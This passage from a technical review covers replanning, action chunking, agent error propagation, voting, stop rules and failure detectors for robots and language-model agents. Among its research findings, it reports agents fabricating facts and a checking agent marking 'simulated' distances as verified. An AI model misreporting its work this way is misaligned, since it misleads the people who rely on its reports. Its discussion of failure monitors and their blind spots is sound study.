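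Averaging the predictions, which is the usual way to use an ensemble, did make the predicted actions more accurate on Robomimic. But on Tool Hang it gave only 42.2% success, less than the fixed delay, so the accuracy gained from an ensemble can't be the whole reason random delays work. Random delays might also help by getting the robot out of a loop of repeating the same movement.

Deliberately building an ensemble can help. Lazzati and colleagues trained several chunking policies separately and combined them, which raised the success rate from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport.

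These results come from robots that receive 15 to 20 commands per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies could not match chunking, but treating each block of five actions as a single action improved them greatly. People update their movements only a few times per second, so neighbouring commands at the higher rate belong to the same movement, and it makes sense to execute them together.

### What happens to an error after the robot makes it?

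The stability explanation assumes that small errors fade while the robot executes a chunk, and the case for frequent replanning assumes that the policy corrects them. Goyal (2026), an independent researcher, tested both assumptions on twelve simulated manipulation tasks in a single-author preprint, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*.

At each of thousands of states, the simulator executed one action with a small random error, about the size of the policy's typical error, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. Goyal compared the result with an undisturbed run and fitted an exponential curve to the distance between them. An error counted as growing if the fitted rate would at least double it over the measuring window, and as shrinking if the rate would at least halve it. The trend also had to stand out clearly from the noise. The table gives the range of shares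 across tasks and sources of states.

| Measuring window | Error shrinks | Small or unclear change | Error grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0–5.5% | 67–96% | 3–31% |
| 8 steps | 0–6.8% | 14–54% | 40–85% |

Errors therefore rarely shrank during blind execution. How often they grew depends on the window, because they tended to grow quickly in the first few steps and then level off. One possible reason is that many robots receive their commands as displacements, so an arm that has moved a centimetre too far stays a centimetre off until something corrects it.

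Goyal repeated the measurement with replanning at every step on the ten tasks that had a trained policy. The error shrank clearly in only 3 to 88 states per task and did not in hundreds of others. Replanning often stopped the clear growth seen in blind execution but seldom reversed it. This is plausible for policies trained only on successful demonstrations, which contain no examples of recovery.

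The theory of Zhang and colleagues requires errors to shrink eventually, not just level off, and the rate of shrinking must hold everywhere in the task. The constant C in the definition of incremental stability does allow an error to grow at first, though. Goyal saw little shrinking within 24 steps, and rates that differed widely between states. The theorem may still describe the arm's low-level controller well, but not an arm that is pressing a part into a socket.

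The measurements are limited because Goyal injected one error at a time, whereas a policy makes new errors continually. Most states also fell into the unclear group over 24 steps, and the preprint doesn't determine which k gives the most successes.

### Where the studies conflict

Tool Hang is the hardest case for the memory explanation, because the expert that Zhang and colleagues used there was memoryless and the learner saw the full state, yet a larger k still helped. One of the two explanations Zeng and colleagues offer is that 100 demonstrations were too few. This is plausible because their own policy did best at k = 4 with that many. Repeating the Tool Hang test with several hundred demonstrations would show whether this is right.

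The other is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues kept only the successful runs, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that this selection could make the demonstrations look as if they came from an expert with a memory. That is hard to reconcile with an expert that acts without randomness, because it takes the same action in a given state whether or not the run later succeeds. Discarding the failures therefore doesn't make its actions appear to depend on earlier states.

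The stability explanation fits the same task, Tool Hang, poorly. Goyal found that an injected error shrank over 24 steps in only 1.4% of the demonstrated Tool Hang states and grew in 31.3%. The median growth rate was the highest of the study's four Robomimic tasks. If blind execution helps on Tool Hang, it is probably not because errors quickly disappear.

The studies also differ on how much memory matters. Lazzati and colleagues estimated how much the demonstrators relied on memory in each Libero task by comparing predictions from the latest image with predictions from older ones. These estimates correlated only weakly with how much chunking helped. The amount of data may partly explain the difference from Zeng and colleagues, since 50 demonstrations per task is well within the range where compounding error matters. The estimate may also understate the importance of memory, because it averages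 prediction error over whole recordings. A short pause hardly affects that average, but a robot that gets stuck in the pause fails the task.

The amount of training data could also explain why longer memory sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies conditioned on a full history usually perform very poorly, and they suspect that such policies need far more examples. Most of the policies that succeeded with longer memory were trained on 200 or more demonstrations.

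These explanations are compatible. Zhang and colleagues accept that chunking keeps robots trained on demonstrations with pauses from stalling, and Zeng and colleagues accept that compounding error matters when data are scarce.

### Chunks of variable length

The best k may also change during a task. A robot can move its arm through empty space without feedback, but needs feedback to insert a gear. Some systems therefore learn to choose how many actions to execute before replanning. Others cut a chunk short when the policy seems uncertain, for example because its predicted actions vary widely or differ from those it predicted at another moment. This resembles event-triggered replanning, except that the trigger is the policy's uncertainty instead of a difference between prediction and observation.

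Zeng and colleagues object that these methods only balance the drawbacks of short and long chunks, without addressing why small k fails. Goyal objects that a policy's uncertainty differs from the effect an error will have. A policy can be confident where a small error would grow.

Goyal trained a neural network to recognise such points from camera images and the robot's own position sensors. Given one state where an error grew during blind execution and one where it shrank, the network ranked them correctly 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task (guessing would give 50%). It was much worse at estimating how fast an error would grow. Its predictions were also less reliable when the policy replanned at every step, because the result then also depends on how the policy reacts.

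### When is k = 1 best?

Replanning at every step works best when the policy usually responds correctly to a new observation. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, this required about 200 demonstrations or more, and either a memoryless demonstrator or enough past images to show what the demonstrator was doing. The table-leg task required 16 to 20 images, or about two seconds. The policy must also compute fast enough that the robot doesn't have to wait at every step.

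A larger k, meaning more actions between replans, is better for a robot that has learned from a few dozen human demonstrations and receives only one or two images as input, provided that a low-level controller keeps it steady. A larger k is also better for robots that receive 50 or more commands per second. If the system is unstable on its own, a large k is dangerous, but k = 1 can also fail, so the demonstrations need to include recoveries from errors.

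An engineer can vary k without retraining the policy, so testing several values is worthwhile. Zeng and colleagues found that choosing the best one can raise the success rate by tens of percentage points. The test needs repeating whenever the policy gets more data or a longer memory, since both tend to lower the best k. It should also include versions of the policy saved earlier in training, when small values of k usually worked best. Testing only the final version can make k = 1 look worse than it is.

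## Does replanning help language-model agents?

Language-model agents benefit from replanning after a step fails. But replanning before every step often makes them no more accurate, and it may require the model to process several times as much text. Like a robot policy trained by imitation, a language model can respond badly to its input, which includes a record of its own earlier mistakes.

### Planning the whole task or one step at a time

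Suppose an agent must use a database to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) use this question in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* to illustrate how agents plan tool calls, which are requests to outside software. The agent needs four calls: find Google, find Instagram, follow the link from Instagram to its parent company, and compare the two staff numbers.

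In plan-then-execute, the language model writes all four calls before any runs, with placeholders for the results it doesn't have yet. Ordinary software then runs the calls in order. In the other design, the model reads each call's result and reasons about it in words before writing the next call. This loop is usually called ReAct, after a method from 2022, and is still a common default for agents that use tools.

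Plan-then-execute is older than language models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a preprint that surveys 1,547 papers, describes two systems from 2022 and 2023 that adapted the approach to language models. LLM+P used a language model only to translate the problem into a formal specification, and a classical planner then produced the plan. SayCan had a language model propose steps for a robot and weighted each one by an estimate of whether the robot could carry it out.

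| Design | Planning horizon H | Replanning interval k |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute, no replanning | Whole task | Whole task |
| Plan-then-execute, replanning on failure | Rest of the task | Until a step fails |
| ReAct | 1 | 1 |
| Lookahead search | Several steps | Usually 1 |

The second row is a form of event-triggered replanning. H = 1 for ReAct is a simplification, since a language model can sketch a longer plan while it reasons, though ReAct doesn't require it to. ReAct and plan-then-execute differ in both H and k, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference in their results.

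### When the transcript contains mistakes

A receding-horizon controller plans from a new observation of the world, but a language-model agent plans from its transcript, which contains the instructions, the results of its tool calls and everything it has written so far. If the agent wrongly wrote at step 3 that Google owns Instagram, that sentence is still in its input at step 20, and a new plan can rely on it as easily as on correct information.

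Rahman and colleagues found that agents made far more errors after an earlier error, but hard tasks alone could produce that pattern. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of earlier errors from that of task difficulty by planting errors in the transcript. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

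Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake couldn't explain the decline.

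The cause could have been the length of the transcript or the mistakes in it. To find out, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Three much larger language models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It possibly happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

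Deleting the history reduced the effect, but asking the language model to check its own answers did not remove it. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. The software had also removed earlier reasoning from the transcript, which may have helped.

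### Do newer language models still repeat recorded mistakes?

Many agents can't ignore what they did before, because they have to build on it. The preprint *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models that reason before answering. Each model attempted problems with no extra material, then again after being given a wrong solution and told to check it first. The wrong solutions came from three of the stronger openly available models in the test. The table combines the results on 60 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

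| Language model | Correct with no draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The two strongest language models lost only two or three points, which could be chance with so few problems. Qwen3-32B lost 15 points, although reasoning had prevented such losses in Qwen3 models on the running-total task. The results most likely differ because the models in that task never looked at their old answers, whereas here they had to read the incorrect draft.

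Cheng and colleagues found that explicitly warning the language model that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem in the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. After the warning, new attempts still resembled the structure of the wrong draft more closely than attempts made from scratch did. An error message gives a replanning agent the same kind of warning, and leaves the failed attempt in the transcript.

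*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, reports larger effects in chat. When conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained incorrect answers, performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. The test sets were small, with 43 geometry problems and 50 coding problems that the language model had already failed once. Nobody in these conversations pointed out the mistakes, whereas in agent tasks a failing test can reveal them. Across the paper's experiments, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

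Training can help, but the kind of training seems to matter. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models (2025)*, a preprint, language models trained on examples of planted errors followed by corrections became good at correcting planted errors but not their own. DAgger addresses the same problem in robots by collecting corrections in situations the learner has reached. Nam and colleagues inserted errors into the conversation and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer however the language model reaches it. Performance after mistakes, including the model's own, was 43–60% better than with the same training without the inserted errors.

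The effect is much weaker in some strong reasoning models, but the study that found large drops included Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these three experiments on newer language models involved a long task with tools.

### How often should a language-model agent replan?

Otani and colleagues compared planning one call at a time with planning all calls at once and replanning only when a call failed. They used about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts in databases or Wikipedia, and ran each question three times with each of four language models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash.

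The two methods were within 4 percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of language model and dataset. In two others, Gemini-3-Flash did 15 and 17 points worse when it planned step by step. In the remaining one, Qwen3 did 10 points better on the Wikipedia questions when it planned step by step. Step-by-step planning also wasn't reliably better on questions that needed longer chains of calls.

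Planning step by step consistently required models to read more tokens (words or parts of words) than planning ahead. On one database, GPT-4.1-mini read 119,000 tokens per question when it planned step by step, with 81% accuracy, and 44,000 when it planned ahead, with 80% accuracy. Much of the difference came from rereading the descriptions of the 27 available tools before every call. On the Wikipedia questions, which needed only two tools, models read 1.4 to 1.9 times as many tokens when planning step by step.

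The cost grows faster on longer tasks because the transcript gets longer too. If the instructions take m tokens and each step adds n, an agent that plans at each of T steps reads

Tm + nT(T − 1)/2

tokens. For m = 2,000, n = 500 and T = 100, that is 2.7 million tokens. With k = 10 it is 245,000. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the first figure, to 10.4 million.

Shortening the transcript reduces this cost and can remove old mistakes. Some agents replace the transcript of finished parts of the task with a summary, but the summary may omit something a later step needs. Chen and colleagues describe such omissions as a known weakness of generic summaries and mention ACON, a method that adapts the compression to what later steps will need.

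Planning at every step can also trap an agent in a loop. Otani and colleagues counted how often an agent repeated an identical tool call. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini-3-Flash did this in 45.5% of cases when it planned step by step and in 5.9% when it planned ahead. When the search tool returned only its top result, and so failed more often, the shares were 66.9% and 13.9%. In one run, the agent had to check whether the film director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. It searched for his occupations, got an error, and submitted the same search again.

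The researchers suggest that requiring the agent to plan the whole remaining task encourages it to change its approach. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 rarely repeated calls under either method, so k = 1 does not always cause loops.

These results apply to tasks where failure is easy to notice. A call counted as failed if it returned no valid result, and the researchers' changes to make the tools less reliable mostly produced empty results, which triggered a new plan. If the database had returned a plausible but wrong company, the agent that planned ahead would have continued with its plan, while an agent that read every result might have noticed the error. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful for exploration and in environments that change quickly.

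Chen and colleagues argue that agents should replan more often in more uncertain environments, but they concede that nobody has tested this cleanly. Some agents start with a full plan and switch to choosing one step at a time when it fails. According to Otani and colleagues, designers still choose the signals that trigger this switch largely by rule of thumb.

### Looking ahead

An agent can check every result and still choose badly because it considers only the next step. The delivery robot had this problem when it picked the shorter corridor without seeing the locked door at the end. The preprint *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning has the same weakness.

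One study tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, on questions whose answers it had to find by following links through a network of facts. The network always contained a route to the answer. The model either picked the link that looked best at each step, tracked several of the best-looking routes at once (beam search), or simulated where each link would lead before choosing. Accuracy fell as the routes got longer, but more slowly with simulation.

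Mistakes at the start caused most of the damage. The first two methods often chose links that seemed best at first but led away from the answer. All three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the agent to take a correct first link, and all three failed when the forced link was a bad one. The look-ahead agent often recovered from its own mistakes, while the other two rarely did.

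They also proved that looking only at the next step can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent rates action A above action B, but A leads nowhere and B leads to 100 points. The agent picks A and gets nothing, and we can make the loss as large as we like by raising the reward for B. Keeping the ten highest-rated options doesn't help if ten useless actions rank above B, but simulating each action reveals the reward.

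This proof depends on ratings that ignore later consequences, so its relevance to a language model depends on how well the model's judgement of the next step reflects the rest of the task. The small language model in these experiments did poorly at this. A stronger one may do better, but the proof can't show whether it would.

The researchers' method, FLARE, is receding-horizon control with a language model and k = 1. It simulates many possible sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. They report that Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often outperformed GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. However, in the experiments on links, the agent knew exactly where each link led. An agent on a website has to predict what a click will do, and may be wrong.

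### Replanning on live websites

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested replanning with 104 tasks on real websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. The main language model was GPT-5-nano. It divided each task into subgoals, then tried to achieve them by clicking, typing and following links. If a subgoal failed after several attempts, the agent could revise its plan once.

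The researchers compared the plans with subgoals based on expert annotations. The share of these subgoals with an exact counterpart in the plan fell after replanning, from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in plain language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal notation that lists what must be true before and after each step. Yet with both kinds of plan, the agent completed more subgoals and more whole tasks after replanning.

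These results needn't conflict. The first plan is based on how such websites usually work, while the second can reflect what the agent found on this one. If a site has no filter for price, a plan to sort the results instead will match the human plan less well but is more likely to work. Agreement with a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether replanning has helped.

Replanning also gave the agent more attempts, which could explain some of the improvement. GPT-5-nano judged whether subgoals and tasks were complete, though the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning.

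Better plans could solve only part of the problem, because a new plan doesn't help much if the agent can't carry out the steps. Even with the human plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. A third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't work. In 10.4% of failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times.

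### Errors that survive a new plan

In the preprint *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced where errors entered 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. The most common errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%), followed by fabrications (26%), such as a fact the agent had never looked up.

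Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent returned to the same loop in another form. For example, an agent that wrongly believes Google owns Instagram can repeatedly replan its searches without questioning that belief.

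The sample contains only failures, so it can't show that replanning seldom works. There are also no figures for how often human judges would agree with the language model's classification. But the pattern suggests that a new plan should include a check of the beliefs the old one relied on.

Replanning on failure can't catch errors that cause no visible failure. In several runs, an agent passed placeholder text to a tool where a real access key or file path belonged, and the tool reported success. In another, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

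Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading evidence the agent had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and that rechecking beliefs against the environment could have done so in 43%. For fabrications, the most direct remedy would often have been a rule against storing any fact without its source. The researchers didn't test these judgements by rerunning the tasks with the safeguards in place.

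### Undoing actions

One remedy for a mistake in the transcript is to rewind. The agent saves copies of its state, called checkpoints, and returns to one from before the mistake. This removes the false belief from its input, whereas ordinary replanning leaves it there. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again after rewinding.

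Rewinding also has a drawback, because an agent that has forgotten a failed attempt may repeat it. A short note such as "the search by name returned nothing" could prevent this without keeping the whole attempt in the transcript. The note may still influence the next attempt, though probably less than a full wrong draft would.

Restoring the agent's state doesn't change the outside world. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" would have no record of doing so, but the account would keep the wrong name. To undo such an action, the agent or its software has to take another one, such as changing the name back. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, although the agent can apologise afterwards.

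An agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint may repeat an action it has already taken. If it pays an invoice, makes a mistake, and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no record of paying and may pay again. Payment systems often guard against duplicates by giving each request a unique key and ignoring a second request with the same key. But a language model writes the request again and may word it differently, so the key may not match. The record of completed actions therefore has to be kept outside the state that the agent restores.

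We can't tell from the 95 runs how common this problem is, since 92 of them involved no action on a shared or outside system.

### Splitting a task into steps and voting on each

Another approach to errors that leave no visible trace is to get several independent answers to each step and take the majority. Designers split the task into small steps and give each step to several fresh copies of the language model, with only the information needed for that step. A wrong answer stands out because the other copies disagree with it. The copies also don't see a long transcript of earlier mistakes.

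The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, shows how effective this could be. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Suppose each copy gets a move wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that all wrong answers to a step are identical, which is the worst case for voting. The table shows the chance of completing a task without an error.

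| Votes per step | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 74% | Practically 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.003% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 70% |
| 9 | Over 99.99% | 99% |

A task a thousand times as long needs only four more votes per step for the same 99% chance of success. But the longer task still takes more than nine million calls in total.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the copies err independently. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading most copies to the same wrong answer, extra votes make that error more certain, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is at most 37%, however many copies vote. The method also requires steps that someone can define in advance and answers that software can compare, which is easier for moves in a puzzle than for paragraphs in a report.

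Experiments with voting on whole answers have given mixed results. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B became steadily more accurate when it took a majority vote over independent attempts, and less accurate when it repeatedly revised its previous attempt. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues asked language models to add up many numbers in one go, and voting on the total only slightly increased how many numbers they could add. Voting at every step catches an error before the next step builds on it, but by the time of a vote on the final total, each attempt has had many chances to go wrong.

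## When should an agent stop on its own?

A new plan or another vote helps only if the agent can still finish the task at an acceptable risk. Otherwise it needs a stop rule. The simplest is a timeout, such as giving up after 150 steps on a trip that normally takes 100. A timeout limits wasted effort, but a robot heading for a stairwell may fall long before the timeout. A better rule compares the expected outcome of continuing with that of stopping.

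### Is the task still worth continuing?

Suppose a successful delivery is worth 10 points, a crash costs 40, and stopping is worth 0. If p is the chance of success, the robot should continue only if

10p − 40(1 − p) ≥ 0

which means p must be at least 80%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure is a crash, the chance of completing n more steps is 0.99ⁿ. This stays above 80% for up to 22 steps, so the robot should continue only if it has at most 22 steps left.

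More generally, let success be worth B, failure cost C and stopping be worth S. The agent should continue if

p ≥ (S + C) / (B + C)

| Success | Failure | Stopping | Chance of success needed | Most steps left at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40 | 0 | 80% | 22 |
| 10 | −40 | −10 | 60% | 50 |
| 10 | −2 | 0 | 17% | 178 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | No limit |

In the second row, stopping is itself harmful, for instance because the parcel contains medicine that someone needs today. The last row describes a test that gives wrong answers and unanswered questions the same score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this encourages a language model to guess, since guessing can raise its score but can't lower it.

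The steps already taken don't appear in the formula. At the start of a 100-step trip the robot's chance of success is 37%, so it shouldn't set out. But if it has completed 78 steps safely, it should finish. The chance of success rises as fewer steps remain. A robot that was right to set out therefore has a reason to stop only if it learns something new, for example that a wheel has started to slip.

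The 80% threshold also assumes that the robot can't stop later. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the floor ahead is wet, and that the robot will certainly crash if it drives on a wet floor but will otherwise complete the delivery. Committing to the whole trip now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 points. If the robot can safely drive closer, look at the floor and stop if it is wet, continuing is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The value of continuing therefore has to include the chance to stop later with better information.

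### Dropping a behaviour before it ends

The same comparison applies to parts of a task. Many agents choose among behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the end of the corridor". Reinforcement learning calls these behaviours options. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three things:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent can start the option
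- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching each state.

For example, an agent can start the option "open the door" wherever there is a door, and the option ends when the door is open. The termination condition can also depend on what has happened since the option began, so an option can time out.

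An agent that always waits for an option to end can miss better opportunities. Let Q(s, o) be the expected total reward if the agent, now in state s, continues with option o until it ends and then chooses further options as usual. Let V(s) be the expected total reward if it chooses a new option immediately. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent never lowers its expected reward by dropping an option whenever

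Q(s, o) < V(s)

The expected reward is strictly higher from any state where the agent has some chance of dropping an option this way. Sutton and colleagues call this "interrupting" an option, but here it counts as a stop rule because the agent makes the decision from its own estimates.

The proof starts with an agent that applies the new rule only to its current option and afterwards behaves as before. Its expected reward changes only if it drops the option in some state s, where the expected reward rises from Q(s, o) to V(s). The same reasoning applies when the rule is extended to the agent's next option, and to the one after that, so no extension lowers the expected reward. In the limit, the agent follows the new rule throughout.

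In one simulation, an agent had to cross an open area using seven options, each leading straight to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. When the agent could drop an option early, it cut the corners and needed 474 steps, compared with 425 for the shortest possible route. In another simulation, the agent had to move a weight from position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the weight to rest at 1, and the other could bring it to rest at 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. Switching options while the weight was still moving cut the time from over 200 steps to 121.

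The improvement needs little extra computation because an agent that plans with options has usually already calculated Q and V. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the method to agents that maximise their average reward per step.

### Why later methods add a switching cost

The theorem requires correct values of Q and V. If the estimates are noisy, the agent can switch back and forth between options that are about equally good. A switching cost helps prevent this.

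Agents that learn their own options can also end them too often. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained such agents on Atari games and found that the options soon ended after every step. This is understandable because single actions are enough for an optimal policy, and nothing in the game rewards an agent for keeping an option. If the agent always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) equals that value, so continuing the current option can at best tie with choosing again.

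Harb and colleagues therefore subtracted a cost η whenever an option ended. The agent then has a reason to drop an option only if

Q(s, o) + η < V(s)

The cost represents the computation needed to choose again and leaves a margin for errors in the estimates. In the game Hero, the final score was 2,625 without the cost, 20,100 with η = 0.02 and 13,490 with η = 0.03. Scores in Asterix rose and fell in the same way. The best value depends on the size of a game's rewards, so designers have to tune it for each game.

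A fixed cost can also keep an agent on an option that is no longer useful. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that depends on the state. This cost is the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative, or zero if an alternative is at least as good. The agent can't learn the cost by maximising its reward, because it would set the cost to zero, so a separate part of the training fits the cost to the difference in value.

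The researchers tested the method on Pinball, a simulated task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After 250 attempts they moved the goal. Over the next ten attempts, the agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% when the cost was fixed. It is not known whether the cost and the values always converge when the agent learns both together. The cost is also close to zero when two options are almost equally good, which is when small errors in the estimates are most likely to cause a switch.

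### Estimating the chance of failure

A stop rule depends on the agent's estimate of p. In the delivery example, if the robot estimates a 90% chance of success and the true chance is 70%, it continues and scores 5 points less on average than if it had stopped. The average loss from a wrong decision is at most 50 points times the error in the estimate.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a bound of this kind for a language-model agent that can hand its task to a stronger model partway through. The agent hands over when the expected cost of continuing is higher than the expected cost of handing over. The extra cost from bad decisions then depends on the agent's calibration, meaning how closely its estimates match its actual success rate. Confident predictions of success that turn out to be wrong are the most harmful errors.

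A robot can estimate its risk of failure from signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several proposed actions or between successive action chunks. Some robots use these same signs to decide when to cut a chunk short. A robot can also measure how much its current situation differs from those in successful runs. Both kinds of signal can mislead, because a policy can be consistently wrong and a robot may still succeed in an unfamiliar room.

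*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that learns from failures as well as successes. It works with vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, a small neural network takes the policy's internal activations as input and produces a failure score. The network is trained on complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

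The table compares SAFE with other detectors in simulation. Each figure is the chance, in percent, that a failed run receives a higher score than a successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. "New tasks" are tasks not in the detector's training data.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's uncertainty about its own output | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Disagreement among 10 proposed actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
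| Disagreement between successive chunks | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Distance from stored successes and failures | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| SAFE | 81.4 | 78.0 |

Each average covers four combinations of policy and test environment, except in the first row, which covers two, and the third, which covers three. SAFE's lead on new tasks comes mainly from one combination that had only two new tasks. In two of the others, a method based on disagreement did slightly better. SAFE is much faster, though. It takes less than a millisecond per step, while generating ten proposals instead of one makes one policy 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

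SAFE also performed best on a real robot arm, in tests on 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs each. In two of the examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of its gripper. The robot can still try again if it drops a block, but a glass may already have broken by the time the alarm comes.

### How false alarms add up

A failure score becomes a stop rule when the designers choose a threshold. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of other steps, it will stop

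1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

of 100-step runs in which nothing is wrong. To keep this to 5%, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.05% per step, and for 1,000 steps about 0.005%. Real scores change gradually, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs and spoil fewer of them. However, the lower rates are safe in either case, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

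A stricter threshold delays real alarms. Suppose the score varies with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 when the robot is working normally and around 3 when it is failing. If the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of normal steps, each step after a failure begins has a 75% chance of raising an alarm. Reducing false alarms to 0.05% lowers that chance to 39%, so the average time to an alarm rises from 1.3 steps to 2.6.

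Designers can calibrate on whole runs instead of setting a false-alarm rate for each step. For example, they can record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new successful run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding the threshold, however long the runs are and however the scores vary within them. This is called conformal prediction. SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during the run.

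The 5% limit holds only if the new runs resemble the calibration runs, and they may not when a robot gets a new task or moves to another building. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered scenes can make robot failure detectors more robust to such changes. The limit also doesn't restrict missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Even a well-calibrated alarm isn't always a reason to stop. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. If 10% of all runs fail, the chance of success after an alarm is 36%. That is below the 80% threshold of the robot in the first example, so it should stop. If only 1% of runs fail, most alarms are false and the chance of success after one is 86%, so the robot should continue.

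*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a limit on false alarms to language-model agents. Simple classifiers used the model's internal activations to predict, from the first round, whether the agent would eventually fail. The designers set the share of successful runs that must survive all the early checks together, for example 90%. If five independent checks split this limit equally, each would have to let through about 98% of successful runs. Ruan and colleagues instead optimised how to divide the limit between rounds, which at a 90% target saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check.

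### Will a language-model agent quit if it may?

A language model can also judge the risk for itself if its instructions allow it to quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks, such as withdrawing cryptocurrency or giving a courier access to a building. The user's requests were well-intentioned but left out something important, such as which of two people named "Alice Smith" in the address book the agent should let in.

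Each language model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second permitted it at any time, and the third required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Permission alone raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. The explicit rule raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows results for four of the language models with the explicit rule.

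| Language model | Quit rate | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
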